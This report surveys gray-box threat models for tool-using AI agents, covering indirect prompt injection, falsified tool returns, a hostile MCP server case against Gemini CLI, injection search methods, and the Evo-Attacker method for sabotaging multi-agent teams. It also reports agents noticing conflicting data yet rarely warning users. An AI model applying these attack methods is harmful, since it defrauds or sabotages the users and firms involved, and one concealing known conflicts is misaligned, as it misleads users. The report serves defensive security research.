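# Gray-box threat models for AI agents: attackers who control tool services but not the model

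## What an attacker can read, change and know when an AI agent uses tools

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a request, carries out any action specified in the reply, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back, repeating these steps until the task ends. The actions go through tools such as a search engine, an email account, a payment interface or a code interpreter. Many of these tools belong to someone other than the agent's operator, and the model often runs on yet another company's computers, so even a small task can send text through machines that several organisations control.

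A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows, can read and can change, and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Test results mean little without one, because a defence that holds against a stranger who can only send emails may fail against the company that hosts the mailbox. Gray-box threat models for agents concern an attacker who can read or alter some of the traffic between an agent and its tools, or between the agent and its model, but cannot access the model's parameters, the trained numerical weights that determine its output.

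### One turn of an agent

Suppose a small firm's assistant receives a request to pay supplier Harlow Printing's March invoice. The agent software sends the request to the model provider, along with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a list of available tools. The model replies with text containing a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and its arguments. The software passes the call to a tool service, here an invoice archive, which sends back a tool return containing an amount of 1,840 pounds and a bank account ending in 4471. The software appends the return to the conversation and calls the model again. The model's next reply contains a tool call to the bank.

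Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Attacker*, write each such interaction as a triple (id, args, r), where id identifies the tool, args holds the arguments and r is the return value that the agent observes. The errand contains two of them:

- τ₁ = (fetch_invoice, {Harlow Printing, March}, r₁), with r₁ = {1840, account 4471}
- τ₂ = (send_payment, {1840, account 4471}, r₂), with r₂ = a confirmation from the bank

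By this definition, r is what the agent receives, which differs from what the service sent if anything altered it on the way. The arguments of the second call come directly from the first return, so whoever controls r₁ can influence the payment without tampering with the bank's side of the exchange.

| What passes | Between | Who can hold it in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Request, system prompt, list of tools | Agent software to model provider | Any router on the way; the provider |
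| Reply with id and args | Model provider to agent software | The same parties |
| id and args | Agent software to tool service | Any gateway on the way; the service |
| r | Tool service to agent software | The same parties; outsiders may have written some of the content inside r |
| The conversation so far, now including r | Agent software to model provider | Any router on the way; the provider |

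A gray-box attacker could hold any of these positions except the provider's, since the provider holds the model's parameters and a hostile provider is a different problem. The firm could lose its money in several ways. Someone at the invoice archive could swap the account number in r₁, which is data falsification because it changes the facts without adding an instruction. Someone whose text ends up in r₁ could add a line telling the agent to send the payment elsewhere. A router, an intermediary that decrypts an agent's requests and forwards them to a model provider, could rewrite the args of the payment call on their way back from the model. Someone who controls r₂ could report that a successful payment had failed, and the agent may well pay again. Even an attacker who changes nothing learns who the firm's suppliers are and what they charge.

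The added line of text is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction placed in content that an agent will read so that the agent follows it as if it came from the user. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), agent software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the tool returns into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. They also distinguish direct prompting attacks, which the person typing carries out, from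 indirect ones, which a third party carries out, often with the user as the victim.

### Rival meanings of "gray-box"

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system fares in the worst case. Black-box attacks assume little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. Examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has the parameters but not the training data. Read literally, the second example makes anyone who downloads an open model's weights without its training data a gray-box attacker, whereas Hofer and colleagues call the same person a white-box attacker.

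The taxonomy lists what an attacker can do separately from what the attacker knows. For generative models, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and "resource control", meaning the power to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. Rewriting r₁ is a case of resource control, so strictly speaking, it does not determine whether an attack is white-box, gray-box or black-box.

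Papers on agents have not kept to this meaning. Yan and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has compromised a tool channel, and so has access to live traffic, but cannot access the agents' internal parameters. A tool channel is the whole path of a tool call and its return, including the service.

Several works use "gray-box" in a sense closer to NIST's, to mean that the attacker has partial knowledge. Their definitions don't require the attacker to be able to alter messages. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, a review of 85 papers, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) write that a gray-box attacker may have seen architectural designs, training regimes, logs and documentation, and suggest an insider with limited authority as a typical case. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat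 Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, describe partial knowledge of the architecture or the training process. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by language models, the attacker gains partial knowledge from public programming interfaces or reverse engineering.

*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to extract private data from an agent's memory, defines gray-box access differently. Its black-box attacker submits prompts and reads responses, while its gray-box attacker also receives the model's highest-ranked candidates for each token of the response, with their log probabilities. Some commercial interfaces return this data on request. NIST would classify this as a richer form of query access.

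"Greybox" also has a meaning in software testing, where it refers to the tester's view of the running program. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a greybox method in which the tester records the sequence of tools an agent calls and uses it to choose the next test input. The attacker in the same work cannot touch the agent system and controls only outside resources such as websites and tool servers.

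Other papers describe similar access under different names. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can insert text into the database an agent retrieves from but cannot see the model's parameters. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection and data leakage, the attacker can write or influence tool outputs but cannot access the weights, the system prompt or the running process. The paper calls this an "application-layer threat model" and does not label it black-, gray- or white-box.

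From here on, this report uses "gray-box" as *Evo-Attacker* does, but extends it slightly to include the connection between agent and model. The attacker can read or change some of the traffic but cannot see the model's parameters.

### Five questions to put to any attacker

Even in that one sense, the label is too vague. It is more useful to ask five questions about the attacker: what they can read, what they can change, what they know in advance, what they want, and what limits them.

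*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a paper on spying on agents through their web visits, describes its attacker in nearly these terms. The attacker runs a website and reads the requests that arrive there, including which pages the agent opens, in what order and when. They can also place a link or pop-up to their site on a page the agent will visit, but they can change nothing else. They know nothing beforehand about the user's query or the content of that page. They want private information about the user. They cannot see traffic to other websites, modify the agent or its model, or watch the network through an internet provider, a VPN operator or a DNS resolver (the service that turns website names into addresses). A reader can tell from this list who might be such an attacker, but not from the word "gray-box" alone.

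An attacker's prior knowledge varies independently of its access to the model, and Hofer and colleagues treat it as a separate axis. In their "single-task" setting, the attacker knows the user's exact request and details such as file names and addresses. In the "task-universal" setting, the attacker knows only the general kind of work the agent does and must write one injection that works for many requests. In the Harlow invoice example, a single-task attacker knows that a payment of 1,840 pounds is due this week, while a task-universal attacker knows only that the firm has an assistant that pays bills. The distinction matters less for an attacker inside the tool channel, because the arguments of each call reveal the task as it unfolds.

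Many published results cannot be compared because the attackers have different goals. Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Hofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it causes a particular unauthorised action, which a program confirms by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. In *AgentSecBench* the attacker succeeds if the model reveals a planted secret, emits a specified override token or selects a forbidden action. Yan and colleagues count any failure of the user's task. Making a task fail is usually easier than causing a chosen outcome, so an attack with a 40 per cent success rate under one definition may be weaker than an attack with a 10 per cent rate under another.

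An attacker's limits can be physical, as when the attacker sees only one website. Researchers can also impose limits to keep an experiment realistic. One example is an intervention budget, the largest number of tool returns an attacker may change in one task.

### Routes to the traffic

Hossain and colleagues scored the papers in their review from 0 to 5 on several qualities. Clarity of threat model averaged 4.1 and real-world applicability averaged 2.9. These scores are the reviewers' judgements, but they fit a pattern in the literature on tool channels, where authors define an attacker's powers carefully but write much less about how anyone would obtain them.

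Yan and colleagues mention two routes, hijacking network transmissions and compromising third-party services. The first has the longer history. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, described an attacker who can obtain any message that crosses a network and can also take part in conversations as an ordinary user. In the form that textbooks now use, the Dolev-Yao attacker can read, block, replace and forge messages at will, but cannot break the cryptography. Without the right key, the attacker cannot read an encrypted message or forge a signature. The model lets designers assess whether a protocol is sound without guessing which cables or routers an enemy controls.

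TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, is designed to protect against that attacker. When a connection starts, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the two ends agree on keys that nobody between them has. If someone alters the data in transit, the receiving end detects the change and drops the connection. An outsider tapping the line between the firm's agent and the invoice archive can therefore delay or cut the traffic and observe its timing, volume and destination, but cannot read r₁ or replace the account number. To do that, they would need a certificate that the agent software wrongly accepts, a program that skips the certificate check, a connection without TLS, or a foothold on one of the two machines. All of these occur, but a threat model that relies on "network hijacking" should specify which one it assumes.

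TLS protects one connection between two endpoints, but an agent's messages often travel over several connections. Some intermediaries decrypt traffic by design. A company's inspection proxy does this to look for leaks, a hosted gateway to pass tool calls to the right service, and a router to choose among model providers. Each ends one encrypted connection and opens another, and holds the text in readable form in between. Anyone who runs such a machine, or breaks into it, can read the text without breaking the encryption. In Dolev and Yao's terms, that person is a dishonest participant, and encryption does not ensure that the party at the other end of a connection is honest.

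The same holds for the tool service. An intruder who takes over a legitimate service inherits its valid certificate and its customers' trust, reads all the arguments (args) it receives and writes every result (r) it returns. Lupinacci and colleagues justify their attacker with a milder version of this, noting that a third party may host the database from which an agent retrieves its knowledge.

A service can also be hostile from the start. Zhang and colleagues describe a case involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. A user connects a security scanner through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for agents to find and call tools on servers) without knowing that an attacker runs the server. At first the scanner returns harmless warnings, and the user comes to trust it. Later it returns an instruction to read a secret file and send its contents to an outside address.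 Gemini CLI treated this plainly worded instruction as suspicious and ignored it, so the researchers searched for subtler wordings. Vetting the scanner at installation would have found nothing wrong, because its early output was harmless.

The weakest of these attackers controls no machine in the channel and only writes something that an honest service will deliver, such as an email, a product review or an invoice. AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, models this attacker by placing the attacker's words inside realistic content, for example in the body of one email among others. This attacker controls part of one r and normally sees none of the args, whereas a hostile service controls all of every r it sends and sees each request before it responds. Results for the weakest attacker are therefore a poor guide to what a hostile service could do.

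### What hidden parameters protect

Every gray-box attacker in the sense used here lacks the parameters. What that costs them is easiest to see in the optimisation problem that Hofer and colleagues write down for prompt injection:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; P_{\theta}\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here x_fixed is the text the attacker does not control (system prompt, user request, tool definitions), x_adv is the attacker's text, C places that text inside the content the agent retrieves, y* is the output the attacker wants, and θ is the model's parameters. An attacker who has θ can compute gradients, which indicate how each possible token change would affect the probability of y*. The best-known gradient-based method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses them to list promising substitutions, tests these, keeps the best one and repeats.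 Without θ, the attacker cannot run this search on the victim model.

Attackers who control tool services but not the model can run Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs only the ability to send inputs and read responses. One language model drafts injections, the target responds, another model scores the response from 1 to 10, and the search continues from the more promising drafts. If the victim uses a commercial model, the attacker can buy access to the same model, build a similar agent around it, and practise on that instead of the victim's own agent. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's prompt templates and tools.

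The researchers ran both methods on 80 pairs of user task and attack task. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2 per cent of trials without using the model's parameters, while GCG, which uses them, succeeded in 24.1 per cent. Parameters may still help an attacker, because a better gradient method could reverse this result. The researchers attribute the gap to GCG's instability under a reasonable computing budget, and their TAP used GPT-5, a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B, to draft its injections.

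TAP succeeded about 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5 itself, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, and injections that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on small open models did not transfer to it. Hidden parameters do seem to have been an obstacle here. A year earlier, Vassilev and colleagues had cited work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content, to note that attacks found on open models do transfer to closed ones. The two findings can both be right, because an injection against an agent has to end in a correct tool call, which is harder to achieve than a forbidden paragraph, and Hofer and colleagues optimised theirs only on models of about four billion parameters. They did not test whether injections optimised on a large open model would transfer better.

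The protection largely disappears for an agent built on an open model. The attacker can download the same weights and run the gradient search on their own hardware, without access to the running copy.

Many attacks need no search. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote their malicious text by hand, without tailoring it to any particular model, and planted it in a retrieval database. Fifteen of the 18 models they tested in 2025 ran malware on the host machine. Those agents had access to a command terminal, which helps an attacker considerably, and newer models may resist more often. Data falsification requires even less. To redirect the Harlow payment, an attacker needs write access to r₁ and a plausible account number, and the change works on any model that copies the number faithfully into its next call.

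## Services and connections that return false facts

Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) measured data falsification in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, soon after chatbots gained plugins, add-ons for requesting data from outside companies. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and an early Gemini, both long superseded, with three application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. One API supplied weather reports, one Wikipedia text and one news stories. Each answered a query with a record in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, which the model used to write its reply to the user. The researchers changed the record before the model received it, as a hostile or compromised data service could.

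### Three edits to a weather record

A sample record from the weather service gives the location as London, United Kingdom, at latitude 51.52, with a temperature of 11°C and a partly cloudy sky. The researchers changed locations in three ways, which would alter this record as follows:

| Version | Location name | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Original | London | 11°C |
| Insertion | not London | 11°C |
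| Deletion | (missing) | 11°C |
| Substitution | Sydney | 11°C |

In the Wikipedia text they edited dates. In the news stories they edited the names of people, organisations and places, and there an insertion left the real name standing and added another after it. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Data and model | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather location, GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.1 | 57.2 | 90.7 |
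| Weather location, Gemini | 91.3 | 73.5 | 90.1 |
| Wikipedia dates, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.6 | 30.1 | 73.6 |
| Wikipedia dates, Gemini | 55.8 | 33.7 | 63.8 |
| News names, GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.0 | 11.8 | 84.4 |
| News names, Gemini | 80.7 | 8.2 | 70.0 |

Insertion probably did so badly on news because the true name was still in the story, and the model could answer from it.

The three columns count different things. An insertion succeeds when the extra material appears in the model's answer and the model does not recognise it as extraneous. A deletion succeeds when the model neither notices the gap nor repairs it. Suppose a user asks about the weather in London, an attacker has deleted the location from the record, and the model replies that it is 11 degrees and partly cloudy. The reply is true, but the attack still counts as a success. A reply that named the wrong city would also count. The 93.1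 per cent therefore includes both incomplete and misleading answers.

For substitution, the researchers measured how often the true fact disappeared and how often the false one appeared, then took the harmonic mean of the two rates. With GPT-3.5-turbo and news, the true fact disappeared 95.3 per cent of the time and the false one appeared 75.8 per cent of the time, which gives the 84.4 in the table. If both rates come from the same trials, the false name replaced the true one in at most 75.8 per cent of them. In the weather results, substitution scored higher than deletion in only two of the six comparisons, which gives little support to the conclusion Zhao and colleagues draw from them, that models cope worse with wrong data than with missing data.

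Later studies of faulty tools, with no attacker involved, report separately the outcomes that the deletion score combines. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents over 2,100 runs with faulty tools. Depending on the agent, 19 to 68 per cent of runs recovered and reached the correct answer, and 6 to 26 per cent ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, and the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly reported the failure. When an attacker deletes a field and leaves the rest of the record looking normal, the response contains no such report.

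### A question altered on its way to the model

False facts can also enter through the user's side of the conversation. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied a man in the middle who alters a user's question before it reaches the model. They took 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets and put them to seven models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models such as Phi-3.5-mini. The models had no tools or documents and had to answer from memory. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when nobody interfered, then altered them in three ways:

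- Adding an instruction to give a wrong answer made the models fail on 55.3 per cent of questions on average.
- Adding a false sentence on the subject, such as one crediting Marie Curie with a Nobel Prize that went to Barbara McClintock, made them fail on 42.9 per cent.
- Adding a sentence taken from an unrelated question made them fail on 26.3 per cent.

The unrelated sentence serves as a control because it distracts the model without giving it relevant false information. GPT-4o averaged about 83 per cent accuracy with either the unrelated sentence or the false one. Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 70 per cent with the unrelated sentence and 30 per cent with the false one. The instruction produced a different ranking. GPT-4o-mini, among the most accurate models on unaltered questions, fell to 14.7 per cent, and the researchers suggest that its skill at following instructions made it more vulnerable.

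They also trained classifiers to detect tampering from the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. The classifiers worked best against the added instruction, because a false sentence changes uncertainty less and sometimes lowers it. With Mistral-7B on one question set, the instruction raised average entropy from 0.34 to 0.78, while the false sentence lowered it to 0.30.

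This attacker's text reaches the model as part of the user's own message, so an added instruction seems to come from the person the model is supposed to obey. A compromised data service can write only into the tool return. Fastowski and colleagues tested lies against answers that the model already had, but a data service's lie often has no such answer to contradict, because agents often call tools for information they lack.

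### Instructions and false facts

An attacker can use a tool return to give an agent instructions, which is indirect prompt injection, or false information, which is data falsification. An agent given false information can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing. In the Harlow Printing errand, an agent that paid the account listed on a falsified invoice would be doing what its user asked, but with the wrong account number.

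Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested the first kind of attack. In their tests, malicious API providers added text to tool returns that asked the agent to reveal user data, change its task or produce a particular output. These attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 86.0, 26.0 and 34.7 per cent of trials respectively. Each altered return contained a request to the agent, which an ordinary weather report or price list would not. A filter can look for such requests, and developers can train a model to ignore them.

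*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. An agent asks which of several shops had the highest revenue. The correct return is Store B, with $450,000, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the label to Store A. The amount is plausible, the format is right and the tool reports no error. The agent would receive the same text if Store A really had earned the most. A defence that scans for instructions therefore finds nothing, and the return also passes a check that the amount is positive or within a normal range. Detecting the change requires other evidence about the shops.

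*PIPES* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one component of a tool response and uses it to convey information outside that component's proper role. A customer review claiming that the shop has already refunded an order would be an example. The review contains no instructions, but a defence that tracks where each claim came from could catch it, because a review is not a proper source for refund information. A service that controls the entire record can evade that defence by putting the same false claim in the refund field.

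### When the model already knows the answer

A model can catch a false fact without outside help if it already knows the true one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often 14 models do this. In their main experiment, the agents answered 418 factual questions using a web search tool whose results the researchers had rewritten to support a wrong answer. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false answer reached the agent and then appeared in its final reply.

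How often agents adopted a false answer depended heavily on the kind of falsehood. When it was a real value easily confused with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, agents adopted it 68.0 per cent of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers in 36.9 per cent of cases, and values borrowed from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, in 12.6 per cent.

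People give agents search tools to supply facts the model lacks, so a high adoption rate is not a fault in itself. Yang and colleagues also report an override rate, which counts adoption only on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool. For plausible lies it was 56.4 per cent. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Adoption rose from 59.7 per cent for facts that never change to 76.6 per cent for fast-changing ones, and the override rate stayed above 50 per cent in every group.

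Stronger models did somewhat better in a smaller test of plausible lies, which ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the questions. Adoption ranged from 48.9 to 59.3 per cent and override from 33.3 to 40.0 per cent. With only one run per question, the margins of error are too wide to rank the four models.

Agents can check a tool's arithmetic by redoing it, but they often accept wrong results. Yang and colleagues had the main 14 models calculate with a code tool and multiplied the numbers it printed by a hidden factor. When the error was no more than a factor of two, the models adopted an average of 35.5 per cent of the wrong results, but they varied widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4 per cent, although each could solve more than nine in ten of the problems unaided. Agents adopted 14.7 per cent of wrong results when the error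 reversed the sign, against 56.3 per cent when it did not.

The source of a wrong number also mattered. Six of the models adopted 40.2 per cent of the false results when the code tool returned them, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the rates were nearly equal. The available tools also differed between the conditions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to apply findings about altered user messages directly to tool returns.

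Models sometimes repeated false content even when their written reasoning mentioned a conflict. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted a plausible wrong number, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0 per cent of runs and the correct value in 64.2 per cent, but the model warned the user in 6.9 per cent. Across all 14 models and both the search and code tools, 4.2 per cent of the replies that adopted false content included a warning, and one model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of these.

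### When a second source helps

An agent without prior knowledge of a fact needs another source to check it, and how useful that source is depends on whether the attacker controls it too. To test this, Tao and Yin falsified what a tool returned but left the underlying tables intact, so an agent could discover the error by looking at the original rows. Most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows, which made checking very easy. Even so, task success for a GPT model fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. On 34 numerical tasks run with the same software, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100 to 32 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 100 to 68 per cent.

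When the attacker falsified only the first relevant return, running the task a second time corrected many of the errors, even without an instruction to be suspicious. When later returns could also be false, agents sometimes checked again, received more false evidence and kept the wrong answer. An attacker who plans lies over many steps can also make each lie consistent with the one before it.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found a similar boundary with older models. They tested questions that require facts from several pages and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate search results. It scored 22.3 when the tool returned no evidence, and even lower, 9.5, when every search returned plausible but wrong passages. When the first result was misleading but later searches were accurate, it scored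 39.1.

Yang and colleagues' search test is one of the persistent cases, because further searches returned the same false answer. This may be why telling agents to verify conflicting results with more tool calls cut adoption of plausible lies only from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent in the six models they tried.

A weaker attacker who falsifies only part of what a tool returns leaves the agent some unaltered evidence to compare. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), Zhan, Zhou and colleagues asked five agents to judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages. Without an attack, the agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9 per cent of the time. One false passage in ten raised that to 40.2 per cent, excluding cases where the agent declined to judge, and five in ten raised it to 57.9 per cent. False passages written in plain news-agency prose misled the agents more often than those written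 formally and full of citations. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may weigh conflicting passages better.

For the Harlow payment, the agent could guard against a false account number by checking it against the firm's own record of the account it paid last year and stopping if the two differ. Querying the invoice archive again would not help if an intruder controls it.

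## An attacker who controls one agent's tools in a multi-agent system

When a firm splits a task among several agents that send each other messages, each agent can check the others' work. Suppose the firm that owes money to Harlow Printing has one agent fetch invoices, a second check them and a third pay them. A false account number now has to get past the checker. To find out how often false tool returns survive such checks, Yan and colleagues built Evo-Attacker, a language model that learns to falsify what one agent's tools return so that the whole team fails its task. They define the attacker's powers more exactly than most papers on agents do, so readers can compare those powers with the ones the attacker had in the experiment.

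### The attacker's powers in symbols

Yan and colleagues describe the team as a graph, G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E is the set of one-way links along which they send messages. In the invoice example, A contains the fetcher, checker and payer, and E contains the links from fetcher to checker and from checker to payer. In each turn t, an agent a works from its role, its tools and the messages it has received. C_t(a) denotes the tool calls it makes in that turn, each with its arguments and return r.

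The attacker chooses one target agent, a*, and holds all of that agent's tool channels. It reads every call that a* makes and every return, and keeps them in a history:

$$H_t = \bigcup_{k=1}^{t} C_k(a^*)$$

The attacker can replace a tool's return r with a false version r′ before the target agent a* receives it. It cannot alter outgoing calls, read messages between agents, or see any agent's internal state. If the fetcher is the target, the attacker would see the request for the March invoice and could change the account number in the reply. It would not see what the fetcher then told the checker, or whether the checker objected.

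A failure indicator, J(o), defines the goal. It equals 1 if the final outcome o misses the task's success criteria, for instance because an answer is wrong or a program does not compile, and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to make failure as likely as possible while altering at most B returns in the whole task:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[J(o)] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ altered returns}$$

Under this definition, the attacker can win even when the team is careful. If the checker spots the wrong account and blocks the payment, the invoice stays unpaid and J(o) = 1, although the attacker gets no money. The results therefore measure sabotage, not how often an attacker could steer a team into a particular wrong action.

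Sabotage would be easy without the intervention budget B, because an attacker who controls all of an agent's tools could return nothing every time. Yan and colleagues impose the budget because frequent changes might set off a detector. The idea of attacking only at selected moments is older than language-model agents. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) described a "strategically-timed" attack on neural networks that play games such as Pong. The attacker measures the gap between the probabilities the network assigns to its most and least likely moves, and alters the network's input only when that gap passes a threshold. According to *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), such attacks still had to alter about 25 per cent of steps and relied on the network's action probabilities. A gray-box attacker does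 not have those probabilities, so Evo-Attacker has to use the calls and returns it observes to decide when to attack.

### Choosing the moment

Evo-Attacker starts with an empty memory, so its first attacks have no examples to draw on. Each time the team fails its task, Evo-Attacker stores the whole episode. Each entry records the context (the agent graph, the task and the target agent) and the sequence of calls, changes and false returns. Yan and colleagues used 500 shopping tasks and 50 programming problems to build this initial memory.

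From then on, when the target agent calls its tools, the attacking model writes a search query about the situation and retrieves the most similar past successes from memory (five in the main experiment). The model checks whether those successes fit the present case. It can then attack, search again with a better query, or leave the return alone. Leaving it alone saves the budget for a better opportunity when the return matters little to the task or the tool's format is too strict to allow an unnoticed change. To attack, the model picks one call from the current turn and writes an instruction for changing its return. A separate step carries out the instruction and leaves the rest of the return as it was. Against the invoice team, such an attacker might leave a list of suppliers unchanged and wait for the invoice itself.

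### Learning from the final outcome

A decision to wait may pay off only many calls later, and the attacker finds out whether it worked only when the task ends. Yan and colleagues deal with this by giving every step of an attempt the same credit, which depends on how the attempt ended. For a complete attempt ζ, the reward is

$$R(\zeta) = \mathbb{I}\big(J(o)=1\big) + \lambda \cdot R_{\text{struct}}(\zeta)$$

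The first term is 1 if the team fails and 0 if it succeeds. R_struct penalises malformed output and exceeding the budget, and its weight λ is 0.5.

The training method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The attacker makes eight attempts, and attempt i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R(\zeta_i) - \text{mean of the eight rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the eight rewards}}$$

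Suppose the team fails in two of the eight attempts and the attacker incurs no penalties. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The two successful attempts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and the other six each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every query, judgement and edit in the two successful attempts more likely, and everything in the other six less likely. A pointless query in a successful attempt gets the same 1.73 as the decisive edit. But over thousands of attempts, pointless steps should appear about as often in unsuccessful attempts as in successful ones, so their effects tend to cancel out. The update applies only to text the attacking model wrote, not to the victims' messages or the tools' returns.

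The reward also counts failures that the attacker did not cause. With no attack, a team of three agents working as equals failed about a third of one set of programming problems. Comparing attempts at the same task corrects for some of this, because if the team fails all eight times, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from that task. The memory has no such correction. It keeps any episode that ends in failure, so some of its "successful attacks" probably come from tasks that the team would have failed anyway.

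### Results on six tasks

In the main experiment, the victims ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and the attacker on the smaller Qwen3-8B. The budget was three altered returns. Yan and colleagues organised the victims in three ways:

- In the flat design, three agents talked as equals in a shared conversation, and a separate model acting as judge drew the final answer from it.
- In the chain, three agents worked in a fixed order and the last one wrote the answer.
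- In the hierarchical design, agents sat on three levels, each parent had two agents below it, and messages passed only between a parent and its children.

The six tasks came from five public test suites. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and MultiAgentBench supplied a coding task and a research task. DeepResearch Bench asks for long reports based on many web sources. In WebArena, agents operate realistic websites, and in WebShop they buy products from a simulated store. The programming agents had tools such as a code executor, a test runner and web search. The research agents could search the web and academic papers, summarise text and manage citations.

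For comparison, Yan and colleagues also ran four older attacks. Forced Output, from the study by Xiong and colleagues, pushes an agent to produce a particular output. InjecAgent hides instructions in content such as web page summaries, Web Fraud replaces genuine links with fraudulent ones, and Prompt Infection plants instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. The table gives the team's score on each task. The "best older" columns show its score under the most damaging of these four attacks.

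| Task | Flat, no attack | Flat, best older | Flat, Evo-Attacker | Hierarchical, no attack | Hierarchical, best older | Hierarchical, Evo-Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.5 | 46.3 | 38.6 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| MultiAgentBench, coding | 66.2 | 48.8 | 39.2 | 69.6 | 58.3 | 49.7 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | 80.0 | 61.4 | 54.6 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 34.8 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 38.5 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
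| WebArena | 33.3 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 35.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| WebShop | 61.6 | 46.9 | 35.3 | 65.2 | 52.6 | 40.9 |

Yan and colleagues set aside 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems for the memory, leaving 114 for the test. The flat team's score fell from about 77 solved problems to about 44. The chain's score fell further, from 75 (65.8 per cent) to 38 (33.3 per cent).

Evo-Attacker did more damage than every older attack in all 18 combinations of task and team design, but its lead was often modest. On HumanEval in the flat design, it lowered the score by 28.9 points, compared with 21.2 for Forced Output alone. That gap is about nine problems and could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 18 combinations.

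The comparison also favours Evo-Attacker because the score counts failed tasks, which Evo-Attacker is trained to cause. InjecAgent could trick an agent into leaking a file, but the score would not count the leak if the agent still solved its programming problem. Yan and colleagues do not state whether the older attacks were also limited to three altered returns.

### Whether other agents catch the error

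The older attacks weakened considerably in the hierarchical design. Prompt Infection cut the HumanEval score by 14.5 points in the flat team but by only 5.2 in the hierarchical one. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the layers of agents filtering out obvious tampering. Evo-Attacker weakened less, lowering scores across the six tasks by an average of about 23 points in the flat team, 24 in the chain and 20 in the hierarchical team. But a full three-level hierarchy with two children per parent has seven agents, so an attacker who controls one agent's tools controls a smaller share of the team. That alone might explain some of the difference.

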